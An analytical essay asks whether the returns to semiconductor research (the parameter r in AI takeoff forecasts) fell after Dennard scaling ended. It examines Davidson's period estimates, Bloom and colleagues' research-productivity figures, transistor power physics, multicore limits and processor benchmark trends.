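# Have the returns to semiconductor research stayed constant since Dennard scaling?

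## What the returns parameter measures and why its stability matters

The returns to semiconductor research are how much computer chips improve for a given increase in research. Since the early 1970s, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a processor about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and they have spent more and more on research to keep it going. Economists relate the two trends with the returns parameter r, which is the number of times hardware performance per dollar doubles each time the total research done to date doubles. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use r to project how fast chips would improve if AI systems did the research.

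Such projections usually take a single value of r from several decades of history and hold it fixed. The way chips improve changed more than once during those decades, most sharply when Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. Dennard scaling is the rule that a smaller transistor, run at proportionally lower voltage, is faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. These changes may have altered r.

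### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying equation in 1995 to describe productivity in the whole economy, and later researchers applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta × A^(-beta) × I^lambda

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of the technology. For chips it can be price-performance (computing operations per dollar of hardware, written FLOP/$) or transistor density (the number of transistors per unit of chip area). The left side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of A.
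- I is research effort, the research input in a given year, usually spending divided by a price or wage index.
- Theta is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- Beta governs how fast progress gets harder as the technology advances. If beta is above zero, the same effort yields a lower growth rate at a higher A.
- Lambda is the exponent on research effort. If it is below 1, doubling effort in one year less than doubles that year's progress, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.

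The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = lambda/beta.

Some algebra shows why this ratio counts doublings. Set lambda to 1 and multiply both sides by A^beta. The left side becomes A^(beta-1) × dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^beta/beta. Summing over time from the start of the technology, when A was negligible, gives

A^beta = beta × theta × C

where C is cumulative research input, the running total of research effort up to a given year. Now raise both sides to the power 1/beta. With lambda at 1, 1/beta is r, so A is proportional to C^r.

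If r is 5, doubling cumulative input multiplies performance per dollar by 2^5, or 32. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fitted roughly this value to historical data on hardware research spending and FLOP/$. Performance per dollar also grows r times as fast as cumulative input, if both growth rates are continuous (yearly changes in the natural logarithm). With r at 5, performance per dollar grows 20% a year when cumulative input grows 4% a year.

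C has to include research done before the data begin. If an analyst starts the count in 1971 and omits the previous two decades of research, the total grows too fast in the early years. The measured r is then too low at first and appears to rise later, even if the true value is constant.

When lambda is below 1, I^lambda accumulates rather than I, so the formula in C is no longer exact in general. It still holds when research effort grows at a steady rate, because A then grows r times as fast as cumulative input. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* defines r the same way, with inputs that grow at g% giving outputs that grow at g × r%.

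That steady-growth case also gives the quickest estimate of r, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I. When growth isn't steady, this estimate can be far off. Erdil and colleagues tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records. Its efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew at 23%, so division gives an r of about 2.4. A maximum-likelihood fit of the full equation to the same records gave about 0.8. Dividing growth rates over a short stretch of semiconductor history, such as the years just after 2005, carries the same risk of error.

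### Falling research productivity is a different thing

The best-known study of research returns in chips is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. They treated the growth of transistor counts as a steady 35% a year over the same period. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

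Research productivity can fall this way while r stays constant. With lambda at 1, the law of motion makes research productivity equal to theta × A^(-beta), which falls whenever A rises, even if beta and r are fixed. Bloom and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own figures. Dividing the roughly 7% annual fall in productivity by the 35% annual growth in technology gives a beta of 0.2 and hence an r of 5. Among the fields for which they report diminishing returns over the whole period, chips have nearly the mildest, while the US economy as a whole has a beta of 3.4. Research productivity in semiconductors fell fast because rapid growth in research effort led to rapid growth in the technology.

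Continuous growth of 35% a year for 43 years multiplies transistor counts by about 3.4 million, and 3.4 million raised to the power 0.2 is about 20, close to the eighteenfold rise in effort. This shows only that the figures are consistent, since beta came from the same averages.

If A is proportional to C^r, each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. At r = 5 the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% more research than the last, a doubling ten steps later takes four times as much, and one twenty steps later takes sixteen times as much. At r = 2 the factor is 1.41, and at r = 1 it is 2. Ideas get harder to find in all of these cases, even though r is constant. If r falls, the factor itself rises. For example, if r fell from 5 to 2, each doubling would take 41% more research than the last instead of 15% more.

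So the finding that ideas are getting harder to find is not evidence that r changed. It is not evidence that r stayed the same either, because Bloom and colleagues assumed that output grew at a constant 35% a year for the whole period. They correctly note that any slowing of Moore's law would reinforce their result about research productivity, but estimating r would require measuring any such slowdown.

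The choice of lambda has little effect on r, the ratio of lambda to beta. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" sets lambda to 1, partly because measuring research effort by spending already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers, and partly because economists do not agree on a better value. As a check, the paper also tries 3/4, which shrinks the yearly decline in research productivity for chips from 6.8% to 5.1%. Beta shrinks in the same proportion, to about 0.15, so r is still about 5. When effort and technology both grow steadily, the data allow a much better estimate of r than of lambda or beta separately.

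### Why takeoff models use r

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it and more. A model of takeoff has to represent how AI research labour leads to better chips, which then run more AI. The parameter r is the rate at which research converts into better chips. Davidson's model, for instance, projects future FLOP/$ by applying a fitted r to projected research input.

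The simplest version of this loop has a sharp threshold. Suppose hardware supplies all the research input, so that I rises in proportion to A. The law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta × A^(lambda - beta)

up to a constant. If lambda is larger than beta, which is to say r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, and progress speeds up. At r = 1 growth is steady, and below 1 it slows down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the intuition: if doubling the input more than doubles the output, the next doubling can draw on more than twice the resources and arrives sooner. Partial automation and physical bottlenecks complicate the threshold.

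A large decline in r from 5 would matter a good deal for speed, even if r stayed above 1. With lambda at 1, each doubling of hardware performance in this loop raises the growth rate by 74% if r is 5 and by 41% if r is 2. The gap is wider for a fixed amount of research. Three doublings of cumulative input multiply performance per dollar by about 33,000 if r is 5 and by 64 if r is 2.

### The periods, and what could have happened to r

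Chip technology since the 1970s falls into four rough periods. The later periods overlap because chipmakers kept using older techniques as they added new ones.

| Period | Approximate dates | Main source of improvement | Where it bears on the estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | To about 2005 | Smaller transistors that were also faster, at constant power per unit of area | Density and performance rose together, so the choice of A mattered less |
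| Multicore | From about 2005 | Several processor cores on a chip in place of one ever-faster core | Density and usable performance could part ways |
| Specialized chips | From the 2010s | Designs for a narrow class of computations | A rises for some computations and not for others |
| EUV production | From 2019 | Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints chip patterns with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength | Research spending came years before any output |

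Specialization is the hardest of these to fit into the equation. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, added units for 16-bit arithmetic and then tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) treats such features as a route to further improvement, "at least temporarily". A one-off gain like this can sustain the measured growth of A for years, but it is weak evidence about the returns to research after the gain runs out.

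Three distinct hypotheses about r are easiest to picture on a graph of the logarithm of A against the logarithm of cumulative research input, where the slope is r.

If r has stayed constant, the graph is one straight line from the 1970s to the present. Chips could still have improved more slowly in some years, but only because cumulative research grew more slowly. That growth rate changes gradually. In an example of Davidson's, the growth of annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, but the growth of cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%. An abrupt drop in the growth of A around 2005 would therefore be hard to explain if r was constant.

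If r stepped down around 2005, the graph has two straight segments with a kink between them, which statisticians call a structural break. A forecaster should then discard the steeper segment and extrapolate from the later data alone. But a one-time fall in theta, with r unchanged, produces a very similar kink. Suppose r is 5 and theta halves overnight. The slope drops at once to 2.5, then recovers to 3.3 by the time cumulative input has doubled and to 4.5 by the time it has grown tenfold. At growth of 5 to 7% a year, cumulative input takes ten to fourteen years to double, so a one-time fall in theta and a permanent fall in r would look alike for much of the period since 2005, even though they imply quite different forecasts.

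A gradual decline in returns would bend the line downwards over time rather than at a particular date. The law of motion cannot produce such a curve with a fixed beta, so beta would have to rise as the technology advances. One reason to expect this is that chips are getting closer to physical limits, which Forethought cites as grounds for expecting fewer than the historical five doublings. If the decline is gradual, even the most recent value of r is too high for a forecast, because r would keep falling.

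Separating these hypotheses takes more data than one might expect. Erdil and colleagues point out that the law has three unknowns, so estimating them requires the level of A on at least four dates, even with perfect measurements. Fitting the periods before and after 2005 separately roughly doubles that requirement, and noise raises it further. The task is also harder if research and technology both climb steadily, because a plain time trend may then fit the technology about as well as research does. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to US productivity, they could not reject the possibility that research input had no effect.

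## Published estimates for different periods

Davidson's value of roughly 5 comes from a table in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full document behind Davidson's 2023 summary. The table splits chip history into periods, with r falling from about 7 before 2008 to about 4 in the decade after.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research input, per year | Growth of FLOP/$, per year | Doubling time of FLOP/$ | r |
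|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 16 months | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 14 months | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 36 months | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.4% | 28% | 30 months | 5.2 |

Both growth columns show continuous rates, and r is the growth rate of FLOP/$ divided by the growth rate of cumulative research input. The doubling times are calculated from the growth rate of FLOP/$.

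The figures for 1970–2018 are a time-weighted average of the two rows beneath them. Thirty-eight years at 61% and ten years at 23% average 53%. The r of 6.7 therefore mostly reflects the years before 2008 and is a poor guide to the period since.

### Inputs and outputs behind the table

Davidson based his measure of research input on the semiconductor spending data that Bloom, Jones and colleagues had compiled. He used their "PatentNarrow (include equipment)" series, which covers equipment makers as well as chip firms. He extended it past 2015 using recent growth in research spending, then adjusted it for inflation. The spending figures for the last three years of the 2008–2018 window and the last seven years of the graphics processor window are therefore extrapolated.

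Bloom and colleagues divided the same spending by the wage of highly educated workers, while Davidson used a price index. If graduate salaries rise faster than prices, spending adjusted only for inflation grows faster than the number of researchers. Davidson notes this difference and expects it to be slight. Faster input growth lowers the estimate of r, so a wage index would probably raise all four estimates somewhat. It would change the comparison between periods only if real salaries grew at different rates before and after 2008.

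Yearly spending grew about 10% a year at the start of the series, and its growth rate gradually declined to about 4% over 2000–2020. Growth in cumulative input slows later because the total still includes all the research from the fast-growing years, so cumulative input grew 5.4% a year in 2008–2018 while yearly spending grew only about 4%.

The output data are much sparser. For the first three rows, Davidson took FLOP/$ from an appendix to the biological anchors report, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI. He read off values only for 1970, 2008 and 2018. Each growth rate is the difference between the logarithms of two readings, divided by the number of years between them. The appendix converts a chip's speed into total operations by assuming that chips last two years. That assumption cancels out of the growth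 rates, but it means FLOP/$ doesn't reflect any change in how long chips stay in use.

The table splits at 2008 rather than 2005, when Dennard scaling ended, because none of the three readings is from 2005. The earlier row therefore includes three years of the multicore period. This probably matters little. If the slowdown had already begun in 2005, with FLOP/$ growing at 23% a year and cumulative input at 6% until 2008, the value of r before 2005 would be about 7.4 instead of 7.1.

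A more serious limitation is that three readings give only two slopes, with no other data to check them against. Three readings are too few to show whether the slope changed in 2005 or 2008 or had been falling slowly since the 1980s, or to estimate a margin of error.

For the graphics processor row, Davidson used price-performance data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and computing. The row covers 2006–2022 and overlaps with the 2008–2018 row. Its higher r is not evidence that returns have recovered, because both rows use the same input growth. The difference between 5.2 and 4.3 comes entirely from the growth of FLOP/$, which was 28% a year for graphics processors and 23% in the Cotra data. Davidson does not explain beside the table why input growth is 5.4% for both windows, although one is six years longer. A small error in that figure would matter little,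 since the graphics processor estimate would be 5.6 with input growth of 5% and 4.7 with 6%.

That row also has a larger mismatch, because it divides the progress of one kind of chip by research on all semiconductors. NVIDIA's own research spending grew at 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to Davidson's figures, while spending at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, has been growing at 4–5%. If NVIDIA's budget were the right measure of input, r for graphics processors would be about 2, but that budget leaves out the research by TSMC and by the makers of manufacturing equipment that those processors also depend on. Still, if research shifted towards graphics processors during the period, 5.2 overestimates the returns to the research that improved them.

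All four estimates also attribute every gain in FLOP/$ to research. Davidson makes this simplification deliberately and treats larger production as a separate source of computing power. But making more chips can also make each one cheaper, for instance by spreading fixed costs. The estimates of r therefore include any such savings in the historical prices.

### What a constant r would have predicted

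If r had stayed at 7.1 after 2008, cumulative input growth of 5.4% a year would have raised FLOP/$ by about 38% a year (7.1 × 5.4%), or 46-fold over ten years. FLOP/$ actually grew 23% a year, or about tenfold over ten years.

Graphics processors also fell short of this prediction, though by a smaller annual margin. Growth of 38% a year would have improved their price-performance about 460-fold over sixteen years, whereas 28% a year gives about 88-fold. This comparison is looser because the 7.1 figure comes from different chips.

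The growth rate of FLOP/$ fell from 61% to 23% between the two periods, a factor of about 2.7. Growth in research input fell by a factor of 1.6, and r by a factor of 1.7. Since these two factors multiply to give the total, slower growth in research input accounts for a little under half of the proportional slowdown, and lower returns account for the rest. The drop in FLOP/$ growth alone therefore overstates the fall in returns, which was about 40%.

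It is hard to believe that r stayed constant and only appears to have changed because the input data are wrong. For an r of 7.1 to fit 23% growth in FLOP/$, cumulative input would have to have grown at only 3.2% a year after 2008, which is slower than yearly spending grew. That is possible only if spending growth was speeding up, but in Davidson's series it slowed. The yearly spending figures would therefore have to be wrong too.

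An undercount of research before 1970 can't make the estimates consistent with a constant r either, because the true r before 2008 would then be even higher than 7.1.

The table sets lambda to 1. A lower value would slow the growth of the effective research total by roughly the same proportion in both periods, so most of the gap between them would remain.

The comparison is most vulnerable to an error in the 2008 reading of FLOP/$, because that reading ends one period and starts the other. If it were too high, it would overstate growth before 2008 and understate growth afterwards. If it were almost four times too high, correcting it would erase the difference, giving an r of about 6.8 in both periods. An error that large is conceivable, since price-performance depends on which chip and which price an analyst picks. By comparison, the two output measures that Davidson uses for recent years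 diverge by a factor of about 1.6 over a decade.

Modest errors in output have a large effect on the recent estimate of r, because cumulative research grew only about 1.7-fold between 2008 and 2018. If the tenfold gain in FLOP/$ was actually fivefold, r was 3.0, and if it was twentyfold, r was 5.5. The estimate for the earlier period is much less sensitive to errors. Even if the 1970 reading was ten times too low, r before 2008 would still be about 6.5. The table therefore gives fair support for a decline in r from the earlier period, but almost none for preferring 4.3 to 5.2 as the recent value.

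Even a real decline in the measured slope doesn't necessarily mean that r fell, because a one-time fall in the scale constant theta can produce the same numbers. If theta dropped by just under half in 2008 and r stayed at 7.1, the law of motion gives a tenfold gain over the following decade, exactly as observed. The slope would have started near 3.8 and recovered to about 4.7 by 2018. Two readings ten years apart aren't enough to detect a recovery of that size or to tell whether it will continue towards 7.1.

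### The choice of 5.2

Davidson takes the graphics processor figure, 5.2, as his median estimate of the current value of r. He supports it only briefly, observing that returns were very good until 2008, have been less good since, and look a little better for graphics processors. The figure is useful because companies train and run most AI systems on these chips. But the table has no graphics processor estimate for an earlier period, so 5.2 can't show whether returns on that kind of chip have changed.

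He thinks the true value could be higher if returns revert towards their long-run level, or lower if returns today are worse than they were in 2008–2018. He names no mechanism for either. A higher value needs a mechanism more than a lower one does, because a return to 7 requires a new source of improvement as productive as the old one, while a further decline requires only more of what has already happened. However, if theta fell once and r did not fall, some recovery would follow without any new source.

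Davidson describes the numbers in this part of his analysis as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He keeps two significant figures only to avoid losing information about his central guesses, and thinks one would be more appropriate. Later work rounds his 5.2 to 5. Davidson adopts the law of motion because it broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws, but he doesn't regard it as well confirmed.

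His takeoff model also assumes that r declines from 5.2 towards zero as FLOP/$ approaches physical limits. The decline depends on the distance to those limits, but the starting value still comes from a single row of the table.

Davidson's estimate and Bloom and colleagues' results both give an r of about 5, but this is largely a coincidence, so the agreement is weak evidence for the figure. Bloom and colleagues used transistor counts from 1971 to 2014, while Davidson used the price-performance of graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. Davidson's estimate for the long period, where the two overlap most, is 6.7. Both also rely on the same spending records, so an error in those records would affect both estimates.

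### Reuse of the figure

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* cites historical data for the claim that each doubling of hardware research inputs has led to about five doublings of FLOP/$. For details, it refers to a companion essay, co-written by Davidson, which attributes the figure to Davidson's own report. The figure is therefore the 5.2 from his graphics processor row, rounded, and adds no independent evidence.

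The companion essay states that r was about 5 "recently", but *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* drops that qualifier. Without it, a reader could mistake 5 for a long-run average, whereas Davidson's estimate for the whole period since 1970 is 6.7.

Forethought then adapts the number to a world in which AI does the research. The calculation has several steps:

- Historical input includes equipment and materials as well as people. If human cognitive labour makes up 60% of it, doubling that labour alone yields 60% as many doublings, which lowers r from 5 to about 3.
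- Better chips allow developers to run more copies of an AI system and also to train a more capable one. Counting both effects roughly doubles r, to about 6.
- Returns will fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, which brings r down to perhaps 4.
- Some experts believe that the current chip paradigm is near fundamental limits. This justifies a further reduction, to which the essay attaches no number, though it still expects r to stay comfortably above 1.

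The reduction from 6 to 4 depends on whether r is constant, and the essay gives no calculation for it. The essay's reason is that easier improvements are made first, but this doesn't justify the reduction by itself, because each doubling takes more research than the last even when r is constant. The drop from 7.1 to 4.3 in Davidson's table would be relevant evidence, though it has all the weaknesses of the three readings behind it.

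These adjustments matter more than the choice of row. Applied in the same proportions, they lower 4.3 to about 3.4 and 7.1 to about 5.7. All of these values are well above 1, so the choice of row mainly affects how fast chips would improve.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses the same equation for hardware progress as Davidson but does not provide a second measurement of r. The equation relates total research investment to the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. Epoch AI takes the framework from Jones and from Bloom and colleagues, and lets users change the returns to research.

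*GATE* uses phi for the exponent beta, while Davidson uses it for 1 minus beta. With lambda at 1, an r of 5.2 therefore corresponds to a phi of 0.19 in *GATE* and 0.81 in Davidson's model.

In *GATE*'s basic equation for hardware, theta and both exponents are constants. Progress can slow because the technology is more advanced or because investment falls, and the model adds physical limits on efficiency that slow it further. But the basic equation has no term for a one-time change in how chips improve, like the end of Dennard scaling. To represent one, a user would have to choose parameter values that already reflect it, and so would still have to decide which years to fit.

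More recently, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model feedback between research sectors and a second loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, this happens within six years when AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Because chips are only one part of this system, a lower r for hardware could slow it without stopping it, provided the other feedback was strong enough.

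## How the end of Dennard scaling changed what a smaller transistor delivers

Davidson's table shows returns falling after 2008, and the obvious candidate cause is the end of Dennard scaling. Chipmakers have kept shrinking transistors, but shrinking them no longer saves enough power to run all the extra transistors at full speed.

### Dennard's rule in numbers

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, derived the rule while designing transistors about a thousandth of a millimetre in size. A transistor in a processor is a switch. Switching it moves electric charge, and the power this takes is, up to a constant,

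power per transistor = capacitance × voltage^2 × frequency

Capacitance is the charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt, and frequency is the number of switches per second.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, about one generation of chip manufacturing, and lower the voltage by the same factor.

- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
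- Each transistor switches 1.4 times as fast.
- Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, while frequency rises by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor therefore halves.
- Twice as many transistors at half the power each leave power per unit of area unchanged.

A chip of the same size can then perform 2.8 times as many switching operations per second (2 × 1.4) without getting any hotter.

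Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that microprocessors ran at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, when voltage started to fall roughly in line with transistor size. Power per unit of area still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled the clock frequency (the number of steps a processor takes per second) with each generation instead of raising it by a factor of 1.4. They did this by improving circuits and dividing the work into shorter steps.

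Some of the rapid progress before 2005 came from letting chips run hotter, which could continue only until they reached the limits of cooling. An r fitted to those years includes this one-off gain, so it would have overestimated later returns even if voltage had kept falling.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross. This leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature but hardly on the transistor's size. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006).

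Horowitz and colleagues calculate that the most efficient threshold voltage for a 90-nanometre circuit running at 1 volt was about 182 millivolts. Scaling it down by a factor of 1.4 along with everything else would bring it to 130 millivolts and more than triple the leakage. A second such reduction would bring it to 91 millivolts and raise leakage to about eight times its original level. In the most efficient designs, leakage already used about 30% as much power as switching did, so there was little room for increases of that size.

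Designers also couldn't lower the supply voltage alone without slowing the transistor, because its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage.

The change took several years. According to Horowitz and colleagues, voltage began to fall more slowly than transistor size at the 180-nanometre generation in the fastest microprocessors and at 130 nanometres elsewhere. Dennard, Cai and Kumar found that by 90 nanometres, cutting voltage further would raise total power for a given performance. These generations entered production between about 1999 and 2004, so a structural break in the data is unlikely to fall in a single year.

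### The power limit and idle silicon

At a fixed voltage, the same shrink doubles power per unit of area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and frequency rises by the same factor, so power per transistor stays the same, but twice as many transistors fit in the same space.

| Effect of shrinking dimensions by 1.4 | Voltage also falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 times | 2 times |
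| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switching operation | Falls by a factor of 2.8 | Falls by a factor of 1.4 |
| Power per transistor at full speed | Half | Unchanged |
| Power per unit of area at full speed | Unchanged | 2 times |
| Operations per second at constant total power | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

Two generations of this would quadruple the heat from each unit of area, and chips were already close to what cooling could handle. Intel's 80386, an early 32-bit processor, used about 2 watts. A recent server processor uses 270 watts, which is near the most that air can carry away from a chip 2.5 centimetres on a side. Some newer chips use nearly 1,000 watts but need liquid cooling. These power figures come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* by Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026), the opening chapter of the latest edition of their standard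 textbook on processor design, *Computer Architecture* (2025).

The limit on chip power is partly economic. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) questions whether further increases in chip power make economic sense.

If total power can't rise, a chip with twice as many transistors can run only half of them at full speed. After three generations, a chip could run only an eighth. Engineers call the remainder dark silicon. In MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defines it as the fraction of a chip that has to stay off because of power constraints.

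Designers can also keep every transistor running and reduce the frequency, which in the example would have to fall to about 70% of its old value. The chip would then perform 1.4 times as many operations as its predecessor, the same as with half its transistors off and the rest at full speed. In both cases the energy needed for each operation sets the limit. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputes that cores have to go dark. But spreading the power differently doesn't by itself remove the limit on total operations.

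The table's last row implies that doubling transistor density multiplies operations at constant power by 2^1.5, or 2.8, when voltage falls with size, but by only 2^0.5, or 1.4, when voltage is fixed. If research kept raising density as fast as before, r measured on these operations would fall to a third of its old value. It would stay there, unlike the slope after a one-time fall in theta, because every later shrink would also deliver less.

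A fall to a third is close to the worst case, because voltage could still be reduced somewhat. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that a modest reduction between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations would let designers put four times as many processors on a chip, each 32% faster, without using more power. Together, these changes give a 5.3-fold gain over two generations, compared with eightfold under Dennard's rule and twofold at fixed voltage. In logarithms, that is 80% of the gain under Dennard's rule, so r would fall by only a fifth. But the projection assumed that engineers would first solve several manufacturing problems, especially the variation in threshold voltage between transistors.

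So the physics is compatible with a fall in r of between a fifth and two thirds. Davidson's estimates of r fell by about 40%, which is within that range, though he measures operations per dollar, not operations at constant power.

### Several cores in place of one

In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors and, like other companies, began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A slower core can run at a lower voltage, which saves a lot of power. In an example from Hennessy and colleagues, cutting a core's voltage and frequency by 15% each reduces its power to 61% of the original. Two such cores could do 1.7 times the work of the original core for about 1.2 times the power.

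Software benefits from that gain only if it can divide its work between the cores. A program that runs as a single sequence of steps is 15% slower on the new chip. Under Dennard scaling, existing programs ran faster on each new generation of chips without any effort from programmers.

Amdahl's law gives the limit for a program that is only partly divisible. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on n cores and the rest has to run on one, then

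speed-up = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/n)

On 16 cores, a program that is 90% parallel speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16), or 6.4. Adding more cores can't raise that factor above 10, because the remaining tenth of the work still takes as long as before.

Each doubling of the number of cores also helps less than the one before. For the same program, speed rises by 82% from one core to two, by 36% from 8 to 16, and by 22% from 16 to 32. If research kept doubling the number of cores at a steady pace, r measured on this program would decline gradually, with no break at any particular date.

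The size of the decline depends on how much of the program can run in parallel. A program that is 99.9% parallel runs 15.8 times as fast on 16 cores as on one, so Amdahl's law barely limits it with 16 cores. Much of the arithmetic in graphics and neural networks is this parallel, which is why graphics processors could partly avoid the power limit.

But even perfectly parallel programs need power for every core. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) modelled the possible speed-ups for a set of parallel programs. They warned that the failure of Dennard scaling might soon limit the gains from extra cores, as it had limited the speed of single cores.

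### Processor performance by period

The best-known record of the slowdown is a chart that Hennessy and Patterson update in each edition of their textbook. It plots the speed of leading microprocessors on the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, relative to a computer from 1978. The growth rates below come from the latest edition, and the continuous rates and doubling times are calculated from them.

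| Period | Growth per year | Continuous growth rate | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | 22% | 3.1 |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 42% | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 21% | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | Under 12% | Under 11% | Over 6 |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 9% | 8 |

The change of 2003 is clearest in clock frequency, which rose almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003 and has hardly risen since. The chapter's chart of clock rates includes Intel Xeon processors from 2003 and 2022, both with a standard frequency of 3,200 megahertz. The newer one can reach 5,100 megahertz, but only in short bursts.

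At about the time voltage stopped falling, processor designers also ran short of another source of speed, the limited supply of instructions within a single program that could run at the same time. Hennessy and colleagues attribute part of the growth before 2003 to processor designs that found more of these instructions. By 2003 these designs had made processors 7.5 times as fast as improvements in semiconductor technology alone would have. Hennessy and colleagues attribute the later slowdowns first to Amdahl's law and then to the slowing of Moore's law.

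The years before 1986 are also hard to explain by Dennard scaling alone. Transistors were shrinking then too, yet performance grew only about as fast as it did after 2003. The comparison is imperfect because many early computers did not use microprocessors, which improved by about 35% a year. Still, 1986–2003 looks like an unusually good period, so it is risky to use those years as the baseline for measuring a later fall in returns.

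Dividing these growth rates by Davidson's growth rates for cumulative research input gives a rough r of about 5 for 1986–2003 (42% divided by 8.5%) and about 1.6 for the years since 2015 (9% divided by 5.4%). This is roughly a threefold decline, considerably more than in Davidson's own estimates. It matches the fixed-voltage arithmetic partly by luck, because other causes contributed and the input growth rates are averages over somewhat different years.

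The recent value is also sensitive to revisions of the chart. The previous edition's version of the chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), gives growth since 2015 as only 3.5% a year. That would make r about 0.6, below the self-acceleration threshold of 1, whereas the latest figure, 9%, puts it above. The earlier figure was based on only a few years of data, and there were too few results from the newest version of the benchmark to include. The 9% figure is better, but a revision this large is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

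The benchmark measures how fast a chip completes one program at a time, so extra cores that could run other programs add little to the score. But since 2007 the fastest results have used software that automatically spreads a program across cores, so they can reflect more cores as well as faster ones. The chart also joins six versions of the benchmark and does not adjust for price.

### Research spending per doubling of performance

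The physicist Richard Jones compares processor performance with research spending in *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. He objects to Bloom and colleagues' use of transistor counts, arguing that users care about computing power rather than the number of transistors on a chip. Transistor counts kept rising after 2004, while the growth of computing power slowed.

Jones adjusted the spending records compiled by Bloom and colleagues for inflation, then calculated how much research spending it took to double processor performance in each year. Intel, for example, spent $12 billion on research in 2015. If performance grows 9% a year, it doubles in eight years, so at that rate of spending a doubling costs about $96 billion. Jones projected that the next doubling would cost over $100 billion.

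The cost per doubling rose by about 18% a year, both for the whole industry and for Intel alone. Much of the industry's research went into memory and other chips that have little to do with processor speed, but Intel mainly made processors, so the similar rates suggest that this other research doesn't explain the rise. The rise looks fairly steady, with no evident jump in 2005.

A constant r predicts a much slower rise. With lambda at 1, performance grows r times as fast as cumulative input C. If I is the year's spending, that is a continuous rate of r × I/C. A doubling takes 0.69 divided by that rate, in years, and costs I for each of those years:

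cost per doubling = I × 0.69 / (r × I/C) = 0.69 × C/r

Annual spending cancels out, so if r is constant, the cost of a doubling should rise only as fast as cumulative input, which grew about 8% a year over the long run in Davidson's series. The observed rise of 18% a year is a continuous rate of nearly 17%, so on this measure r fell by about 9% a year and halved roughly every eight years.

This result doesn't depend much on the choice of index. Richard Jones used a price index, but a wage index would slow both the rise in cost and the growth of cumulative input, so most of the gap between the two growth rates would remain.

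Slower spending can't explain the gap either. Jones notes that research spending levelled off around 2000, shortly before performance growth slowed. With a constant r, this would have reduced growth, since I/C falls when annual spending is flat and C keeps rising. But spending started to rise again in 2010, and performance growth still dropped from 23% to about 9% a year on his figures. While annual spending is rising, I/C can't fall faster than C grows, which is about 5% a year. That is far too slow to cut growth by more than half within a few years.

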